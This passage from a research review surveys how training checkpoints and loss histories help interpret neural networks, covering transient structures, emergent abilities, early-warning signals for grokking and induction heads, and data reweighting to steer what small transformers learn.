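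The other claim is that history makes information in the final weights easier to find, which only experiments can settle.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested both kinds of benefit for predicting how a network will learn next. They trained small networks on 12 tasks in a row and then on a common task. At four checkpoints, they trained a copy of each network for 100 steps on a new task and recorded how much its loss fell. One predictor used 748 measurements of the checkpoint, including its gradients and the effect of a single trial step. Adding a short summary of the training history increased the prediction error from 1.33 to 1.61. A simpler summary, less prone to overfitting, made almost no difference. But the test used only six training histories, and the researchers estimate that they would need at least 195 to detect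 a 10% improvement reliably.

The training history did help predict a more distant target, the final error of a training run. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, a predictor that used the history had a 30% smaller prediction error than one that assumed no further improvement, and did 13% better than one based on the latest measurements. After 48 passes, it was no longer clearly better than assuming no further improvement. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only while the outcome is hard to predict from the current state, although they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

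### Recovering skills from ten training runs

Loss histories can also reveal which examples need the same skill. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) tested this on short logic problems. A problem might state, in scrambled order, that a is 1, b is not a, c equals b, d is not c and e equals d, then ask for the value of one variable. The researchers treated each position in the chain as a separate skill, since finding e takes more steps than finding b. They tried to recover the five positions by clustering 500 problems.

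| Information used for clustering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings from a separate text model | 23.9% |
| Embeddings from the model before training on the task | 24.8–25.2% |
| Embeddings from the trained model | 38.4% |
| Losses during ten training runs | 61.0% |

Random guessing would give about 20%. The loss histories did best, but they came from ten runs, each with a different random mixture of the five skills. The researchers measured every problem's loss at 120 checkpoints in each run, which gave 1,200 numbers per problem.

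The different mixtures matter because they change the order of learning. If two skills are equally common in one run, the network may learn them at the same time, and their loss curves will look alike. In a run where one skill is much more common, the network will probably learn it first. A single run provides only one set of learning times, so using its checkpoints alone might not recover the skills nearly as well. POLCA needs only one run because it also uses the directions in which the weights moved.

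The comparison may also be unfair to the trained model's embeddings, which came from a model trained on randomly sampled problems for 6,000 steps. In another experiment that appears to have used the same training, models always found the first variable but were right only 48% to 58% of the time on the others, where guessing would give 50%. If a model has not learned a skill, its embeddings are unlikely to distinguish that skill.

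Clustering only the final losses from the ten runs would show how much of the benefit came from having several runs rather than from earlier checkpoints. Clustering embeddings from a model that had mastered all five skills would be a fairer test of the final state.

### Long-lived features

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for benefits of tracking features through a single training run. They trained sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and matched features whose activations were similar from one checkpoint to the next. About 50 features in each model were stable for most of training.

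The researchers compared the long-lived features with features that had similar positions in the final model but had not lasted as long. Removing all the long-lived features at once raised the loss by 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one. Removing the comparison features raised it by 0.57 and 0.14. The difference is clear in the larger model, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in the smaller one.

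A feature's age may therefore help researchers find features that matter. However, a feature counted as long-lived only if several separately trained autoencoders found it, so these features may just be stronger or easier to detect. To test this, researchers could train several autoencoders on the final checkpoint and keep the features that most of them find. If removing those features did as much damage as removing the long-lived ones, the earlier checkpoints would be unnecessary for this purpose.

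### Structures that form and then disappear

Saphra's main example of a leftover is the class-selective neuron, which responds strongly to images of one class, such as cats. Ablations of finished image classifiers had already shown that many of these neurons are dispensable. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues used checkpoints to investigate why these neurons exist.

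In the early and middle layers of a 50-layer classifier, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few. Removing the most selective neurons from these layers generally did more damage early in training than later. Discouraging selectivity from the start lowered the network's accuracy, but discouraging it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. The selective neurons in these layers therefore seem to remain from an earlier stage of training that the network needed. These results qualify Saphra's remark in Quanta Magazine that preventing such neurons from forming improves performance, although earlier studies had sometimes found that improvement in smaller networks. In the last group of layers, selective neurons remained important throughout training.

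A network can also keep using a structure it first developed for another purpose. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters and a third to be labelled, which was of the same type as one of the first two. At first, the networks used induction heads to copy the label of the matching character. Later, they used the label they had memorised for that type, provided it appeared in the input.

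During this switch, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one, while the second-layer heads hardly changed. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the final second-layer weights, the networks behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. Keeping the first layer fixed prevented the switch.

One layer is enough to learn the later strategy, but the finished network depends on both. Removing the first layer's effect on where the second-layer heads attend lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5% (guessing would give 50%). The ablation correctly confirms this dependence, and the training history shows that it arose because the second-layer heads had already formed as part of the induction circuit. *Position* cites evidence that large language models also rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised.

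Sometimes a strategy disappears from a network's behaviour during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from examples. In each run, the rules came from a fixed set. The network could memorise this set or learn ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new rules.

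With 128 rules or fewer, the networks ended up memorising the rules, and with 362 or more, they ended up close to ridge regression. But with 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and later memorised the rules, and their error on new rules fell and then rose again. Testing only the final networks would not show that they had generalised better earlier in training.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity, measured by the LLC. Memorising a moderate number of rules gives a lower loss than ridge regression but requires a more complex solution. In the finished networks, the estimated LLC of memorisation rose above that of ridge regression at about the set size where the temporary stage began to appear. This supports the theory better than stage boundaries alone, because the researchers identified both competing solutions.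 The theory also predicts that networks trained on any fixed set of rules will eventually abandon ridge regression, but those with large sets did not do so during training.

### Different histories, different mechanisms

Networks can also perform a task equally well in different ways. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each network. They tested each set by activation patching, which copies the units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. A set passed if the network then gave the first input's answer. The smallest set that passed more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

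In the two-name task, GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass the 90% threshold. Five models of the same design, which differed from one another only in random seed, needed two each. With a 95% threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others three. In one of them, the number changed from two to three and back during the second half of training.

These differences may exaggerate how much the mechanisms vary. If two heads pass the test 94.9% of the time in one model and 95.1% in another, they meet the 95% threshold only in the second, although the models are nearly the same. The researchers also found all these differences by intervening on individual checkpoints, without needing to know how the networks had developed.

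Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested the effect of training order more directly. The two image classifiers in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained the same way on all ten digits. In five pairs, Mutlu continued this shared training for 50,000 steps. The average accuracy gap was then only 0.18 percentage points, but the activations still differed by an average of 0.19 on a scale where 0 means identical by a standard measure of similarity.

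But the networks in a pair did not compute quite the same function. Each was wrong on less than 2% of images, yet they disagreed on 2.9%, so they made mostly different mistakes. Different activations don't prove that the networks used different circuits, either. Comparing networks that learned the digits in the same order but in different batches would show how much of the difference came from the order of the tasks.

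Evidence from language models is mixed. *Start Making Sense(s)* examined nine versions of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained with different random seeds. According to *Position*, the heads most important for handling words with several meanings were in different layers depending on the seed. Wang and colleagues found much the same overall pattern of susceptibilities in four small models, even though different heads performed induction. Training history may therefore affect which heads perform a function more than it affects which functions the model learns.

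Saphra treats this variation as a research tool. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across many training runs, they are more likely to be connected than if they do so in only one. This method requires many runs, but it may need only their final checkpoints.

### What the methods cost

A 12-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 24 gigabytes, so 154 checkpoints take up about 3.7 terabytes. The optimiser's state, which researchers need to resume training exactly, takes up several times as much space.

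Compression saves some space. *ULPack* (2026) describes a method that uses the previous checkpoint to compress the next one. On part of the language model BLOOM, it reduced checkpoints to 67% of their original size early in training and 46% later. Halving the time between checkpoints reduced the average compressed size from 57% to 53%, so storing twice as many checkpoints would still take about 1.85 times the space. Using checkpoints older than the previous one helped little further.

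Per-example gradients need even more space. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so 10,000 of them for a billion-parameter model would take 20 terabytes. Rosser avoided this in *Gradient Atoms* by compressing the gradients of a small set of added weights.

Kronecker-factored approximations make the curvature matrix small enough to store, but influence functions still require the gradient of every training example that researchers want to rank.

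Posterior sampling requires many evaluations of the loss. Baker and colleagues paid $5,000 per checkpoint to sample the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. At that rate, sampling all 154 checkpoints would cost $770,000.

The largest language models in the studies discussed so far are as follows.

| Approach | Largest model | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering full per-example gradients | 19 million parameters, excluding embeddings | 10,000 tokens |
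| Decomposing compressed gradients | 4 billion | Added fine-tuning weights only |
| Finding directions in recorded updates | 124 million | Groups of parameters |
| Fitting loss histories | 1.5 billion | Individual tokens |
| Influence functions with a Hessian approximation | 52 billion | MLP weights only |
| Data attribution for single heads | 160 million | Checked by retraining |
| Sampling to estimate the LLC | 6.9 billion, by Urdshals and colleagues | One number per checkpoint |
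| Sampling to estimate susceptibilities | 1.4 billion | Individual heads |
| Crosscoders across checkpoints | 6.9 billion | One middle layer |
| Tracing candidate circuits across checkpoints | 7 billion | 40 intermediate checkpoints |

Analyzing the 52-billion-parameter model required only one checkpoint. Static methods have limits too. Bushnaq and colleagues' complete parameter decomposition covered a model with only 67 million parameters, although He and colleagues tested claims about circuits in finished models with up to 7.6 billion.

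### When only the final weights are available

Few researchers can get a large model's intermediate checkpoints, and fewer still can get several training runs of it. Those with only the final weights can still use static and response-based methods.

Researchers can also briefly train a copy of a network on chosen examples and record which abilities or weights change. Hofmann and Mäder tested such a probe on small networks by rescaling some weights without changing any output. The stronger the rescaling, the more the probe's results changed, so further training can reveal differences that ordinary behavioural tests miss. The probe was less useful for recovering a network's history. When they reset some units, it detected the reset immediately afterwards but generally not 100 to 200 steps later.

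Another option is to compare the model with an untrained network of the same design, which anyone who knows the design can create. *Position* notes that sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in untrained networks, so this comparison can expose patterns that do not come from learning. Some developers also release a model from both before and after fine-tuning, and comparing these two checkpoints shows which weights fine-tuning changed.

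Researchers can study earlier stages in a similar open model, such as Pythia, and test whether the components they find also exist in their target model. The comparison can suggest where to look, but it cannot establish when those components formed in the target model or which temporary structures came before them.

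## Whether the signals show when a capability forms and allow it to be steered

Researchers make three claims of increasing strength about signals from training. The weakest is that a signal changes at the same time as a new capability appears. A stronger one is that the signal changes beforehand, so someone watching the run could predict the capability. The strongest is that the signal tracks something the capability depends on, so altering it during training also alters the capability.

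### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Saying that a signal coincides with a new capability assumes that the capability appears at a definite time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a capability can seem to appear suddenly because of the metric researchers chose. They compared models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%.

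*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) checked this with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities, on the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval. Both scores still improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold.

Continuous scores can also make steady progress look sudden. A token's probability is e^(−loss), so if its loss falls steadily from 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to zero, its probability stays below 5% for the first half of the fall and then climbs to 100%.

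Measuring the loss directly avoids this problem. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much public Pythia checkpoints gain from having already seen a random sequence. In one example, the gain rose from 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion training tokens to 9.7 nats at the next public checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion. The metric cannot explain a jump of that size, although the change may have been gradual over the several hundred steps between the checkpoints.

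According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps in ability could be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of digits. Different seeds learned to do this at different times. Some of the smaller models never did, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. The probability of the right token rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, just as several attention heads developed recognisable patterns.

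Baherwani and colleagues then ran the earlier checkpoint with attention patterns copied from the later one. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier network could therefore already use the relevant information, but its heads did not yet attend to the right places. Changing the attention changed the ability, so the link between them is more than coincidence. The result is somewhat inflated because they chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. The method also requires the later checkpoint, so it cannot give advance warning.

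### The order in which skills appear

Capabilities might form in the same order even if their timing varies between runs. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis and tested it in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Their 91 tasks included 53 simple ones, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 that chained simple operations, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy on it passed 80%.

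The models learned the tasks in a similar order across all 45 pairs, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and an average of 0.81. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder combinations. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers dated each task by when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed threshold. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a fraction early without being able to do the task. This is a reasonable defence of the fixed threshold, but the shared order still depends on how one measures emergence.

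Chained tasks emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 they emerged before one component, and in 3 before both. The scoring explains part of this order. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets about 72% of the chained answers right. It therefore passes the 80% threshold on both simple tasks before the chained one, even if combining them requires no new learning.

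Liu and colleagues also predicted the accuracy curves of held-out chained tasks. They averaged a model's internal activations while it performed each task, then assumed that tasks with similar averages would have similar learning curves. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method does not forecast future abilities, because it uses the other tasks' curves from the same run and needs prompts that the model already answers correctly.

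### Warnings before grokking

A useful warning signal must appear before the capability forms, and rarely appear without the capability following. To measure false alarms, researchers need training runs in which the capability never forms.

Most early-warning studies concern grokking. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a measure called the commutator defect. It compares the weights after a training step on batch A followed by one on batch B with the weights after the same steps in the opposite order:

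D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖).

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, H_A and H_B are the corresponding Hessians, and η is the step size. The step on A changes the gradient on B by about −ηH_B g_A, so the two results differ by about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which is zero if the loss has no curvature.

Xu dated the warning to the first measurement at which D exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting value. A network counted as having grokked when its accuracy on new examples stayed at or above 98% for three evaluations in a row.

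| Task | Runs that grokked | Runs with an earlier warning | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating commands into actions (SCAN) | 12 of 13 | 11 | 800–112,000 |
| Tracking the depth of nested brackets | 15 of 16 | 15 | 200–65,000 |

The longest lead times are long mainly because those networks took so long to grok. The warning usually came within the first 3,000 steps, whether grokking followed soon or much later. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the warning came at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The warning is therefore little help in predicting when a network will grok.

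The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. Xu reports no false positives because none of six control runs without weight decay grokked. But a false alarm is a run in which D rises and grokking never follows, and the absence of grokking does not show that D stayed low. In Xu's earlier controls on modular arithmetic, curvature by this measure rose 30- to 50-fold, more than the tenfold rise required for a warning. A likely reason is that D's numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and its denominator to the square of their size, so D tends to rise as the gradients shrink. Gradients shrink once a network has memorised its training examples, whether or not it will later generalise.

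In the bracket task, Xu also pushed the weights once to increase D, which brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. Removing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of learning delayed grokking to about step 4,500. The same kind of push had no effect in modular arithmetic and kept the SCAN network from grokking within its training budget. Removing part of the gradient also limits how the weights can change, so the delay is not strong evidence that D itself matters.

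Howe tested warnings more strictly, using 466 grokking runs and a 5% limit on false alarms. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay before grokking. It failed when interventions in training broke the usual link between the size of the weights and generalisation. Another signal had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs. In one set of arithmetic runs, some networks formed the right structure but never generalised, and no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit.

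### Warnings in language models

Howe then tried to forecast when induction would emerge in 30 two-layer transformers that were trained on an artificial language and differed only in their random seeds. Another 15 networks could not develop induction, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The method forecast induction once a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level.

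Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. Networks with earlier alarms almost always developed induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected induction as it happened. The alarm never went off in the 15 networks that could not develop induction. Howe then tested the rule on new networks without changing it. The rule predicted a 300-step window that contained the emergence of induction in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language.

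The alarm failed in a language designed to trigger it falsely, where knowing the previous token helped with predictions unrelated to repetition. It went off in all ten runs in which induction could not form. Also requiring an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. A component's prerequisites are therefore not enough to predict it, since a network may develop a previous-token head for another purpose.

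The length of the warning also depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to induction, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction at around step 5,950. Howe tested this version of the rule on five new runs with a different learning rate, and induction fell within the predicted range in all five.

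In ordinary language-model training, there is evidence that the warning signal precedes the capability, but no one has yet tested a forecast based on it. In public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, attention to the previous token passed the alarm level before copying appeared. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens already had this attention but showed no benefit from repetition. That benefit had appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. The five Pythia models in the test all acquired copying at about the same point, so they cannot be used to test whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. False alarms cannot be measured either, because there are no matching runs in which induction could not form. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

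Signals that need no known precursor have not filled this gap. Xu compared GPT-2's spectral edge with its loss on held-out text. The loss changed first when each measurement covered ten successive updates, but the spectral edge changed first when each covered thirty. The same reversal occurred in the smaller language model, so which one appears to lead depends on how many updates each measurement covers.

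### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had earlier tested whether a capability needs the internal pattern that forms before it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. During training, some of BERT's attention heads begin to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as a verb's object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure.

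Syntactic attention rose sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, as the loss fell steeply. The model then became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Both changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics. Across random seeds, however, models with more syntactic attention were not reliably better at grammar, so comparing finished models would have provided little evidence that the two were connected.

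The researchers therefore changed the training loss to

loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbours.

A positive λ discourages this attention, and a negative λ encourages it. Discouraging it throughout training prevented the later jump in grammatical ability. Encouraging it improved the model's predictions early in training but made them worse later.

Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears around step 6,000 when they suppress that attention. Suppressing it past that point harmed the model and blocked syntactic attention for a long time afterwards.

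This is strong evidence that the attention matters for learning grammar, because changing one during training changed the other. It is weaker evidence for a particular component, because the penalty applies to every head and makes it harder for the whole model to use information from neighbouring words. It could therefore block several separate grammatical computations at once.

### Deriving the data change in patterning

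Changing the loss requires a way to measure the unwanted pattern at every step. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet instead use susceptibilities to work out which changes to the training data should produce a chosen change inside the network.

Let dμ be a list of small changes in internal measurements, such as one for each head, and let dh be a list of small changes in the weight given to each kind of text. To a first approximation, and ignoring a constant,

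dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the response matrix, here with a row for each head and a column for each kind of text. The task is to choose dμ and solve for dh. There are usually many more kinds of text than heads, so many solutions exist, and patterning takes the smallest.

Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

χ = Σ σ_α u_α v_αᵀ.

Each v_α is a pattern in the data, u_α is the corresponding pattern in the heads, and σ_α is the strength of the link between them. Any data change is a sum of the patterns v_α with some coefficients c_α, plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the heads and only makes the change larger, so the smallest solution leaves it out. What is left produces the response

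χ dh = Σ σ_α c_α u_α.

For this to equal dμ, each coefficient must be c_α = (u_α·dμ)/σ_α. The required data change is therefore

dh = Σ (1/σ_α)(u_α·dμ) v_α = χ†dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. If part of the desired change lies outside all the patterns u_α, no reweighting of these texts can produce it, and the formula gives the closest match.

The invented response matrix used earlier to explain susceptibilities had rows (4, 6) and (6, 4). With this matrix, raising the measurements of the induction head and the multigram head by 1 each requires 0.1 more of both repeated phrases and word endings. Lowering the induction head's measurement by 1 while raising the multigram head's by 1 requires 0.5 more repeated phrases and 0.5 fewer word endings. The second change to the data is five times as large because the link between the data and this combination of measurements is only a fifth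 as strong. Errors in estimating a weak link grow in the same way.

### Speeding up and delaying induction

Wang and Murfet applied the rule to the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer in which the second pattern in the response matrix separates the induction circuit from the other heads. When the target matches one pattern in the heads, the formula reduces to changing the data along the paired pattern. They scored tokens on this paired pattern and gave those most strongly associated with induction 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their usual weight in the loss, training four networks at each weighting.

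With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and attend more strongly to the right tokens. Networks with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Attention scores measured these changes independently of the susceptibilities used to choose the weights.

This result may be compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that emphasising repeated patterns too early holds induction heads back. Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight throughout training, so the later benefit could have outweighed the early harm.

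Besides affecting induction, suppressing the selected tokens changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and raised the loss on ordinary text. Collecting enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Many of the selected tokens were in phrases that had occurred earlier in the text, so someone who already understood induction could have found similar ones by searching for repeated phrases. Training on tokens chosen that way would show whether the susceptibilities improved the selection.

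The experiment is stronger evidence for the link between a kind of text and a function than for the list of heads. Wang and Murfet measured the responses in one trained network and used them to alter the training of others. Induction forms in different heads depending on the random seed, so the data pattern could carry over to a new network even though the heads did not.

### Choosing between two bracket rules

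In another experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to choose which of two algorithms small transformers would learn when both fit the training data perfectly. The transformers classified strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 100%, while one that only counts scores close to zero.

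Since both solutions have the same training loss, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC. The response matrix has one row for each solution, χ_N for nesting and χ_C for counting, whose entries estimate how extra weight on each training string would change that solution's LLC. To favour nesting, the target is to lower its LLC by ε and raise that of counting by ε. If the two rows are perpendicular and have the same squared length a, the patterning rule gives

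dh = (ε/a)(χ_C − χ_N).

Strings that raise the LLC of counting more than that of nesting should receive more weight. To favour counting, the signs are reversed.

The researchers measured 1,024 strings and looked for those with the largest differences. One type, called "almost nested", is correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The other type, called "almost equal", has two more brackets of one kind than of the other and tends to have closing brackets before their matching opening ones. The researchers replaced some of the incorrect training strings with many new examples of one type and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

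| Training data | Expected to favour | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Neither | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Nesting | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned to count. With extra "almost equal" strings, more networks learned to check nesting than with the original data. The mean accuracies would equal the proportions of networks that checked nesting if every network followed one of the two rules exactly, but some networks had intermediate scores. The steering is impressive because both rules give the same answer on every added string, so nothing in the new data indicated which rule the researchers wanted.

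The LLC explained only one of these shifts as intended. Adding "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions. Adding "almost equal" strings was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but it lowered the LLC of both, and lowered it more for the nesting solutions. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order approximation to hold.

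A simpler explanation may be that the strings' bracket patterns make one rule easier to learn than the other. An "almost nested" string looks correct until its last two brackets, but its numbers of opening and closing brackets differ, which may make counting easier to learn. Many "almost equal" strings break the nesting rule early, which may make checking nesting easier to learn. Adding strings chosen for these properties, without calculating susceptibilities, would test this.

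The bracket result also gives no evidence about which heads or weights carry out either rule, because the susceptibilities describe whole networks. To find those components, researchers would have to intervene on the retrained networks and check whether the same parts carry out the rule in each.
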